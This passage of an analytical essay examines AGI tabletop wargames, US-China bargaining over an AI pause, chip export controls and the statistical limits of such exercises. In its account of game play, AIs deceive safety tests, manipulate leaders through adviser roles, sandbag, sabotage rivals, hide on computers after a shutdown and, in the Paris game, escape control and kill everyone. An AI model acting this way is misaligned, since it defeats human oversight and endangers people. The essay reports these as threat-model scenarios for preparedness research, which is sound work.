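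Two games can't settle that question, and their results differed partly because their rules did. The first variant started with an American leadership that already wanted a pause, which may be the hardest thing to get in reality. It can therefore show what happens after a president decides to seek an agreement, but not how likely a president is to seek one. Brazil's refusal is also weaker evidence than it looks if that session followed the rules used in Montréal, because the facilitator would have been playing Brazil, and the fear of opposing Washington would have been one person's judgment about how Brazil would behave.

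The comparison gives a reason not to take much comfort from the cautious Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising, because China's caution may help little if the leading country prefers to race.

### A worked example of the bargaining

A hypothetical example shows why the same worry about catastrophe can be enough to produce a deal if Washington holds it, but not if Beijing does. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 in total. In a race, the United States would get 90 and China 10, unless a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. A deal removes the risk of catastrophe and lets the two countries divide the 100 however they like, but delay and fear of cheating reduce its value to the United States by 15.

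Suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent. The United States then expects 45 from a race. A deal subtracts 15 from its payoff, so it needs a share of at least 60 to do as well. China expects 5 from a race, so it would accept a deal that gives the United States up to 95. Both governments would therefore accept any American share between 60 and 95.

Now suppose the US government thinks the risk is only 5 percent. It expects 85.5 from a race and needs a share of 100.5 to accept a deal. That is more than there is to divide, so by its own estimate it would do better to refuse even if China offered everything.

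More generally, if p is the American estimate of the risk and q is the Chinese one, the United States needs at least 90(1 − p) + 15 and China needs at least 10(1 − q). A deal is possible if these amounts total at most 100.

| American estimate of the risk | Chinese estimate of the risk | Smallest share the US would accept | Largest US share China would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
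| 50% | 50% | 60 | 95 | Yes |
| 50% | 0% | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| 15% | 15% | 91.5 | 91.5 | Only just |
| 5% | 50% | 100.5 | 95 | No |
| 5% | 100% | 100.5 | 100 | No |

A worried United States can get a deal even if China sees no danger, because China gets so little from a race that it gains by accepting a modest share. But even if China is certain of catastrophe, it can't get a deal unless the US government puts the risk above about 5.6 percent. Each percentage point increase in the US estimate of the risk lowers the total that the two countries demand by 0.9, while the same increase in China's estimate lowers it by only 0.1, because the country that expects to win has more to lose in a catastrophe.

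In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, cheating and the fear of it were obstacles to a deal. Here the United States prefers the race, so a perfectly reliable promise from China would help only by reducing the cost of 15.

A deal would become possible if good inspections reduced the cost from 15 to 5. A US government that put the risk at 5 percent would then need a share of 90.5, and a Chinese government that put it at 50 percent would concede up to 95. Evidence of danger could also help. If it raised the American estimate from 5 to 12 percent, a deal would be possible even with the cost at 15.

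China could try to improve its alternative to a deal by catching up. If a race would give the United States 70 and China 30, the United States would need 81.5 at its 5 percent estimate, and China would concede up to 85. But China would have to close much of the gap before superintelligence arrived, and in the "Optimal China" game it had nine months to do so.

A threat could change the numbers in a similar way. If China could convince Washington that it would sabotage the American programme and reduce the winner's 90 to 75, the United States would need only 86.25. But the threat might also provoke an attack, or persuade American leaders to move faster and protect their laboratories better.

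### What the example leaves out

The deal in the example removes all the danger, which no real pause could do. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the agreement in *AI 2040* happens. If that much risk remained and both governments put the risk from a race at 50 percent, the range of American shares acceptable to both would shrink from 60–95 percent to about 71–94 percent. A government that expected a pause to achieve very little would find no share acceptable.

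The example also assumes that the two countries can divide the future like a sum of money. Money can change hands on the day of signing, but most of the benefits of AI would come later, so a country promised 35 would depend on the other side to keep honouring the bargain. The autonomy agreement that the Intelligence Rising facilitators suggested has the same weakness.

The example also leaves out outcomes that a government considers worse than nothing. In the "Optimal China" game, China found American dominance unacceptable, so it might have valued its 10 in a race at zero or less. China would then be keener to reach a deal, but the United States would still demand as much.

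The tabletops also leave out how a pause changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a verified pause in which each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Both sides stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, so neither falls behind the other by complying. However, the world's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating in the fourth year can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner than one that starts in the first, even if both begin equally far behind.

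Kokotajlo similarly warned Rodriguez that if an agreement broke down, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they signed it. If secret work would have taken a year at the start of a pause, and computing power alone limits its speed, ten times as much would shorten the work to about five weeks. Inspectors who needed three months to discover cheating would be fast enough in the first year but far too slow later. The cost of 15 should therefore rise as the pause goes on unless inspections improve, and a government that was happy to sign might later want to leave.

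Finally, the example allows only a race or a deal, but the stronger country could also slow down first. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If so, delay would hurt the United States less than it does in the example, because China would gain less ground in the meantime. The risk is that he is wrong and the United States gives up some of its lead before getting anything in return.

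He also compares a pause with nuclear nonproliferation, in which a leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. He thinks the leader has a stronger reason for restraint with AI, because a country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to destroy it by accident, while under current conditions he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. A president who accepted this would be near the top row of the table, and one who didn't would be near the bottom. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give only a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like their plan will happen.

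### When the AI has a say in the pause

In the "Optimal China" game, the AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests did not reveal this, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. A government that relied on those tests would underestimate the danger. In the worked example, such a mistake could lower Washington's estimate of the risk from 50 percent to 5, making a possible deal impossible even though neither government's goals had changed.

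The AIs also used conflicts between the humans to advance their own goals. According to the participant, an AI that was very good at persuasion could in effect take over even before it became superhumanly persuasive. Past a certain level of AI capability, all the important people needed AI advisers to keep up. During arms control talks, advisers who opposed a pause could then tell each government that the other was probably cheating, and both would find the claim easy to believe. The participant was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the tabletops.

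One player had to represent a large population of AIs. The copies running in OpenAI's data centres had nearly the same instructions, so the organisers treated them as one faction, which made up about 20 percent of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. During a power struggle inside an American laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the instructions. A president who signs a pause needs somebody in the laboratory to carry it out, and in this game it was not always clear who that was.

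Systems in public use did not change the result much, though one account of the game suggests that they could have if a pause had happened. Stopping work on the most advanced systems would still have left the public with powerful ones, which an agreement covering only new training would not have dealt with. By then missile strikes had also destroyed many of the world's data centres, but the AIs still won.

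Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, played in a session at a conference in November 2024 and described it in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. He played OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until a dice roll went against Altman in a power struggle over a merged American AI project, and then played Elon Musk. At one point OpenAI tried to take its alignment concerns to the president, but the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. In terms of the worked example, the president would have had to propose a deal but never received the warning that might have raised the American estimate of the risk.

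The players agreed to a pause at the end, and the game ended well, but Mowshowitz attributes this to the first dice roll, which had given the AIs almost ideal values. The pause was too loose to work, and he thinks the AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. He expects the same game would have ended badly if the roll had gone the other way. A list of games that ended well after a pause could therefore mislead readers unless it also recorded the AIs' values.

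Mowshowitz was also struck by how much pressure the game put on leaders to trust the AIs. Once an AI seems helpful and well behaved, each leader hands decisions over to it, because otherwise a rival who does so will win. Leaders can avoid this only if they all agree not to do it. Such an agreement would also be a kind of mutual pause, but on the use of existing systems. It might be harder to check than a halt to training, since an inspector can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than find out whose advice a president is following.

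Another player's account, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes a game in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI openly went rogue, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could hope for. They responded with an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players concluded that they had lost.

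The governments in this game reached an agreement too late, a danger that players in Robot Insurgency also raised. The Washington group ended by discussing their position rather than playing out the defeat, and largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone else. According to the account, the shutdown had also removed the other AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. Whether those AIs would have helped depends on their values, which the humans could not reliably check.

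In some games, the AIs themselves chose to slow down. In one session, all the AIs were misaligned, yet they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. Such an AI has much the same reason to want a pause as a frightened government, at least until it learns how to control its successors.

In another exercise, the American AI stopped working on more capable systems until the laboratory put people the AI trusted in charge. The United States was still racing China, and the AI was willing to sabotage Chinese progress during the pause. Beijing would have had trouble telling this sabotage from an attack ordered by the US government. A Chinese leader who would have welcomed the slowdown might have retaliated for the sabotage.

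In a third game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what their systems could do, the AI player announced that the systems were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed that the AI was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

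## Chips and computing power as things to trade

Washington can hand over chips on the day it signs a deal, which it cannot do with a share of AI's future benefits. Both sides can count the chips, and the seller can deliver them in instalments and stop if the buyer breaks its word. Chinese AI companies also say openly that they are short of computing power, as Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

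The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Five companies, three of them American, supply the vast majority of advanced chipmaking machines. Washington also claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

McGuire estimated that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on the most generous assumptions. If so, a small part of American production could make a large difference to China, which is why chips look useful to a negotiator and why McGuire does not want to sell them.

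### What a chip deal could contain

In the simplest chip deal, the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. No published account of an AGI exercise describes teams making this trade. Canadian participants discussed whether export controls were necessary, and continued controls were a premise of Sullivan's White House simulations, but neither group of participants is known to have offered to ease them in a deal.

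The timing of such a deal would be difficult, because chips keep working for years after delivery but a laboratory can abandon a safety commitment at any point. An American negotiator would probably want to ship the chips in small batches, and a Chinese one would worry that the shipments might stop once China had changed its laws.

Governments could also agree to limit how much computing power anyone uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead an agreement to restrict the scale of AI training, with inspectors tracking chips to check compliance. Plan A, from *AI 2040*, would also rely on controlling computing power. The commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out that this plan assumes the most dangerous progress depends on large data centres and scarce chips.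 If developers learned to do the same work with far fewer chips, inspectors could miss a violation even if they counted every chip correctly.

Players in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises have come closest to agreeing on limits to computing power. Some groups agreed to a pause or a shutdown, but no published account describes teams negotiating how much computing power each side could keep.

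The United States could also let China use chips that stay where Washington can switch them off. Chinese companies would rent computing power in American data centres, or in a country that both governments accepted. Discussing Chinese companies' use of American cloud services, McGuire said that a halt to chip exports takes a few years to have an effect, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at once. Mallaby objected that the company would first have to know which customers were Chinese, since some might use front accounts.

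Beijing would instead object that the United States could use the switch in a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs, even if China had kept every promise about AI. China might accept the risk more readily if some American data centres were equally exposed, an idea close to the "mutually assured compute destruction" in Plan A. Teams have not agreed to place data centres within each other's reach in any reported exercise.

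### The chip ban in the Paris game

The Intelligence Rising session in Paris is the clearest reported case of players using chips against a rival. The players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour into play, when the story had reached 2026, the American team banned all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, then raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan.

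TIME connects the ruling with Taiwan's chip factories, the most advanced in the world. As long as China can buy chips made there, a war would interrupt its supply. After a total ban, China has less to lose from a war and more reason to seize the factories or deny them to the Americans. But an invasion might wreck the factories, and even intact they would need foreign machines and parts, so a different facilitator could reasonably have decided that the ban changed little. The team's ban was also broader than the real controls, which stop China from buying only the most advanced chips.

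Research breakthroughs then put human-level AI within reach by 2027. None of the teams spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator warned that a catastrophe would eventually happen unless they cooperated. The teams distrusted each other and kept racing. Sometime in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found software vulnerabilities that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with nanotechnology.

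TIME does not report an invasion of Taiwan or any offer to lift the ban. The ban may have deepened the distrust, but the teams' neglect of safety research and one team's decision to deploy contributed more to the ending. The rules also made a bad ending likely, because the game's creators assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. They told TIME that the game is a flawed tool for prediction, and that in Paris they mainly wanted to convey urgency.

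### Missile strikes and Taiwan's monthly output

In the "Optimal China" tabletop, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, much more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the world's total computing power.

Suppose the world's data centres hold as much computing power as Taiwan can produce in 30 months. A month of production adds about 3 percent to that stock. If missiles destroy four-fifths of the stock, a month of production adds about 17 percent to what remains. A country that got all the new chips could overtake a rival within months, even if it had been far behind before the strikes.

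The missile strikes would upset a deal based on how many chips each side already had. The United States could bargain from its large lead in computing power before the strikes, but afterwards a government that controlled or blockaded Taiwan might have the stronger position. The player who described the game doesn't say who fired the missiles or who received Taiwan's chips, so we can't tell whether the attack benefited anyone.

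The same player noted that something similar could happen without an attack if developers invented a far more efficient kind of AI that needed a different chip. Much of the existing stock would then lose its value, and new production would matter most. An agreement on computing power would need a way to adjust its limits after such a change, but the side that gained would have little reason to adjust them quickly.

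Published accounts describe one chip ban and one round of strikes on data centres, but no game in which a team sold chips in exchange for a concession. This is far too little evidence to show that players coerce more often than they bargain. The Intelligence Rising facilitators published no count of agreements, and people who write about a game are more likely to mention a missile strike than a schedule for delivering chips.

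There is still some reason to expect more bans than trades. A government team in Intelligence Rising can ban exports with one policy action, but to trade chips it has to find a willing partner, settle a price and decide what counts as cheating, all in a round of about half an hour. A ban can also lead to a trade, since a team that has cut off the supply can offer to restore it. The American team in Paris had created that option, though perhaps no one thought of using it.

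### The dispute over "chips for safety"

Outside the games, American experts argued for much of 2026 over whether to offer China this kind of trade. Just before the May summit in Beijing, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, defines such a deal as easing controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures.

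In Singer's account of the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. By 2026, he argues, China had begun to take those risks seriously for its own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, had developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. If both governments want to keep dangerous models away from criminals, they can compare testing methods without either one offering something in return. Singer would still keep some things secret, such as the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data.

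MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further and say the talks should not be a negotiation. Each government would share its methods and adopt the safety measures it thought sensible, without requiring the other to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a deal that would give China better chips in return for restricting open-source models, and also think Washington should not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

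Mallaby makes the strongest case for considering a trade. He initially supported the export controls, but told The Wire China in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories were only about six months behind. He worried most that one of them would release an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, which criminals and terrorists could use. The United States could not prevent this by restricting its own companies. He thought loosening chip controls was "a trade worth considering" if it was necessary to persuade China to join a non-proliferation agreement. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and said talks could begin while they remained in place.

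He expected other countries to follow an agreement between the United States and China, because no third country can build advanced AI without technology from one of them. He also pointed out that Washington made nuclear agreements with Moscow without trusting it.

Outsiders would quickly notice a violation of a ban on open-weight releases, because the release would be public. Mallaby does not mention this advantage. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory had carried out its safety tests honestly. However, stopping the next shipment of chips would punish a violation of the ban without undoing it, since nobody can recall a published model.

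Mallaby acknowledged his doubts. His view of China came largely from an eight-day book tour and about 30 conversations, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told him that negotiators can define a nuclear weapon far more easily than an unacceptable use of AI.

McGuire objects that the chips would change the balance of power on which the agreement depended. He argued on the podcast that China already has more energy and data and might deploy AI faster. If American chips helped China overtake the United States, Washington would be in the weaker position and would have to trust China to keep the agreement. He expects export controls to hurt China more as advanced models need more computing power. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he therefore recommends a narrow dialogue and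 maximum pressure through export controls.

Both men's arguments make a trade difficult. If the controls barely slow China, as Mallaby suggests, Washington loses little by lifting them, but Beijing also gains little. If they will soon become a severe handicap, as McGuire expects, China might make large concessions to escape them, but the United States would also give up a lot. A trade makes sense only if China values the chips more than the United States values withholding them. It might, because Chinese companies could use the chips for ordinary business, and Beijing might value an end to controls that Mallaby says it could easily see as an act of aggression.

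The September agreement on an AI incident channel gives Singer and McGuire some support, since the two governments reached it while still in dispute over chips. But China would give up much more by promising to stop releasing open-weight models than it did by agreeing to the channel, because almost all its models are open and it uses them to spread its technology around the world.

### How Washington sold some chips and Beijing turned most away

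In 2026 the US government did let China buy better chips, but it asked for money in return rather than safety commitments. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

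In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China began to admit some in August, but companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

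Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company announced the halt on 17 November. China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to create demand for its own chip industry.

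A president who offers chips therefore needs Nvidia to sell them and Beijing to let them in. China's refusals suggest that offering the H200 would win few concessions in a negotiation, although newer chips might win more. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

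The US government moved to restrict this kind of access in November. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The government could still use these licences in a bargain, by approving a data centre abroad on the condition that it could cut off Chinese customers.

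According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury, whose secretary has also been negotiating with China over AI, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Chip controls already affect US-China relations informally. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. If they succeed, Beijing won't be able to assume that an American president who promises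 chips can deliver them.

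## How much the exercises can show

No government has yet faced an AGI crisis, so nobody can check the players' choices against real ones. Girven says the purpose of RAND's exercises is preparedness, and RAND does not offer them as forecasts.

On this view, a game can be useful even if the players behave quite differently from a real government. For example, the warning from one Robot Insurgency group about compromised phone networks is worth heeding even if few players would think of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Bartels's classification of policy games, which includes "system exploration" games. These draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. Such a game can produce a good list of things to think about without showing how often any of them would happen.

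But preparing for a crisis still takes some prediction. A government can't write every plan that players ask for, so it has to guess which ones it would use. A back channel to Beijing is worth building only if somebody there would answer. Girven also calls the runs a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy, and that claim covers more people than those who played.

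### What it means when four runs agree

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China against a rogue AI. If the four groups were independent random draws from all the groups RAND might have invited, and a share p of those groups would want the same thing, the chance that all four would want it is p⁴. That chance is about 5 percent if p is 47 percent, but only 1 in 625 if p is 20 percent, so on that assumption we can be fairly confident that the view is not rare.

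That 5 percent is the usual cutoff for 95 percent confidence, and the exact limit is 0.05 to the power ¼, or 0.473. So even after four unanimous runs, slightly more than half of all such groups could want something else.

| Number of runs, all agreeing | Lowest true rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

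A result is even less informative when it differs between runs. The warning about phone networks came up in one of four runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 81 percent.

Real runs also aren't independent random draws. RAND held all four within two months, used nearly the same script each time, and found some players on the recommendation of people it had already invited. Groups that read the same papers and know the same people partly repeat each other. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated runs and 1 for exact copies. With this correlation, n runs carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r were one third, the four runs would count as two independent ones, and the lower limit would fall from 47 to 22 percent. Nobody has published an estimate of r for these exercises.

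Smith and colleagues list key issues that analysts picked out after the runs were over, so some of the apparent patterns may be due to chance. If 20 subjects each had an even chance of coming up in any run, we would expect one or two to come up in all four by luck. I would not dismiss the interest in working with China for that reason, since it is an obvious response to a shared enemy, but I would be more suspicious of the less obvious items on RAND's lists.

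Running more exercises would make the results more precise, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the runs share. If the players were all Washington analysts, even a thousand runs would only show what Washington analysts recommend. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario, and RAND's hundreds of simulations might be enough if it published the results in a comparable form.

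Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) note in *Wargames as Data* that, other things being equal, a statistically significant result requires a larger sample when players have more options. Players in Intelligence Rising can take almost any policy action, so even 43 games may contain few situations similar enough to compare.

### Players who already care about AI

RAND began its guest list for Robot Insurgency with officials whose offices worked on AI policy. It then added people from national security agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by its invitees or its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it. These players may find a briefing about a rogue AI more believable than the average cabinet secretary would.

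In RAND's defence, a president in an AI crisis would probably ask many of the same people for advice. Two of the four groups also included current or former senior officials playing roles they had experience in. It also isn't clear that rank matters much. Reddie and colleagues say scholars disagree about this. Some think research on strategic decisions needs policy elites, while others expect elites and the public to behave fairly similarly.

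But players' beliefs matter as well as their experience. The worked example in the section on mutual pauses shows that a deal can depend on how dangerous an American president thinks AI is, and people who work on AI may well differ from other officials on that question. Organisers could easily check this by asking each player beforehand how likely they think a loss of control is, then comparing each answer with what that player recommends.

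### Guessing at Chinese choices

Americans or Europeans who play the Chinese government may act on their own idea of how it behaves. Reddie and colleagues warn that players tend to caricature real countries instead of working through the game's dilemma. Using invented countries doesn't entirely solve the problem. In a nuclear game called SIGNAL, players treated the large nation at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

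The best reply comes from research on whether role-play can predict the outcomes of real disputes. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), students acted out the parties to eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a corporate takeover. They reached the real outcome in 62 percent of 105 simulations. Game theory experts' predictions were right 31 percent of the time, as were those of students who used only their judgment. Picking at random would have been right 28 percent of the time.

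Only one of the eight was a dispute between governments. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries massed troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate, and they did not go to war. The role-players got the outcome right in nine of ten simulations. Green had disguised the names, so the role-players didn't know they were playing Iraq and Syria. They seem to have worked out the outcome from the two sides' interests, which suggests that Americans could predict China's choices fairly well if their briefing described China's interests correctly.

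In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argues that Green's earlier study had biases that favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play is probably larger than the study found. Armstrong has worked with Green on this research, so his opinion is not wholly independent.

AGI organisers can take only limited comfort from this. The Euphrates dispute was comparatively easy to predict, since six of eight game theorists also got it right and there were only three outcomes to choose from. Green could also base the briefing on records of a real dispute, while AGI scenario writers have to guess what each government would want. People played both sides in Green's simulations, so the results support games like Intelligence Rising much more than the one-sided Day After format.

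RAND's players said the United States ought to have a back channel, but they didn't forecast that the United States would propose one and China would accept. The September 2026 agreement to set up an AI incident channel therefore doesn't count as a successful prediction by the players.

### Writing the crisis, ruling on moves and taking notes

Organisers decide in advance much of what happens in an exercise. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents spread around the world in turn 2 whatever the players recommended in turn 1. A fixed script gives every group the same problem, which makes their answers easier to compare. Reddie and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between realism, player engagement and usefulness for analysis. A scripted opponent helps the analysis, but it removes the consequences of the players' actions, which gives them less reason to take the game seriously.

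RAND could find out how much its script affects the results by changing it. Smith and colleagues propose runs in which players can quickly establish who attacked, or in which critical infrastructure is better protected. If players quickly identified the attacker and still hesitated to call Beijing, something other than uncertainty about the attacker would be holding them back.

The facilitator has more to rule on when players face a live opponent. In the Paris game described in the section on chips, one moderator decided that an export ban made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. Two experts might rule differently on the same move, though the usual defence is that somebody has to decide and an expert will decide better than a die alone. Organisers could have a second facilitator rule separately on the important moves and publish how often the two agreed.

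RAND's notes have a similar problem. Comparing several sets of notes should catch many omissions, but the reports still don't give the number of players who held each view. Each player could privately write down a recommendation before and after the discussion, which would take a few minutes. This would provide the count and also show whether the group had persuaded anyone to change their mind.

Secrecy makes this harder to check. Smith and colleagues name none of their players, and outsiders know about many of the AI Futures Project's games only through participants who chose to write about them. Officials have good reason to want anonymity, since it lets them speak more freely about war with China. But organisers can withhold names and still publish the briefing, the rulings, each team's decisions and a count of how the games ended.

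### A wargame with random assignment

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, has a stronger design. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played senior US officials in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats were harassing an American carrier group, and the US Navy had a new AI system that could aim and fire its defences.

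In the first move, each team recommended rules for using the system. The organisers randomly varied the briefing's description of the system's accuracy in assessing threats (70–85 percent or 95–99 percent) and its crew's training (basic or thorough). By the second move, the system had killed Chinese militia members, and the organisers randomly varied China's reaction. Some teams learned that Beijing was claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan. Others learned that it had condemned the United States but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn.

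Teams were assigned briefings at random, so hawkish or inexperienced teams should have been spread fairly evenly across the versions. A difference too large for chance to explain can therefore be attributed to the briefing. Only China's reaction significantly affected the teams' choices. The system's accuracy and the crew's training did not, but with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points.

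If American players in the AGI exercises respond mainly to what China does, organisers who script China's behaviour decide much of the outcome in advance.

The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as RAND's. No one played China, the first move did not affect the second, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective. But each team recorded its decisions on a form with a fixed list of actions. The researchers have also published the briefings and their data, except for details that would compromise the players' privacy, so others can check the analysis or rerun the game.

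### How to test a back channel

The same method could test whether a back channel set up in advance makes a deal more likely. Every game would use the Robot Insurgency crisis, with an American team and a Chinese team in separate rooms. In half the games, chosen at random, both teams' briefings would say that the governments had set up an emergency line a year earlier and had practised using it. In the other half there would be no line, but the teams could still try to reach each other through embassies or in public.

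The organisers would have to define a deal before the first game, for instance as a text that commits each team to a specific action against the AI and that both sign within the time limit. Someone who didn't know which version the teams had played should judge whether the text qualified. The briefing for teams without a line should also mention diplomacy, perhaps by listing the embassies, because otherwise the mention of a line might itself remind the other teams to negotiate.

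The main obstacle is the number of games. If a line raised the share of games that ended in a deal from 30 to 70 percent, 48 games would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If it raised the share only from 40 to 60 percent, the organisers would need nearly 200 games for the same chance. That is a lot, but RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, although those didn't need a second team.

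Organisers could learn more from the same games by also randomising whether the players know who launched the attack. They could then test the suggestion, in the section on emergency channels, that a line might help most when the culprit is unknown.

The choice of players would affect a test like this less, because people unusually worried about AI would appear in both halves. The share of games that ended in a deal might be far too high, but the difference between the halves could still be informative. But if the players were so keen on a deal that they nearly always reached one without the telephone line, adding it could make little difference. And unless some Chinese officials or scholars took part, the result would still reflect how Westerners think Beijing would use the line.

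### AI models as players

AI models could replace human players at far lower cost, and Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) suggests they could play thousands of games. In the study, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, though they sometimes reduced the violence. This is weak evidence about how people would behave. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further and treated one side's gain as the other's loss, so compromise offered little benefit. Behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other two models but won three quarters of those with a deadline, in which it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne adds that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

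Models look more cooperative when asked about cooperation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 25 arms control scenarios, with "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" as the only options. Each model chose to cooperate in between 28 and 59 percent of its answers. When the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original options left out conditional offers, which are what most real negotiations are about. A human exercise with a short list of moves could hide deals in the same way.

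Models also make poor stand-ins for particular people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in geopolitical simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate whole teams in the Taiwan crisis, and found that describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the teams did. Those were models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at playing a character. Until someone shows that they are, organisers would do better to use models to find loopholes in the rules before the human players arrive.
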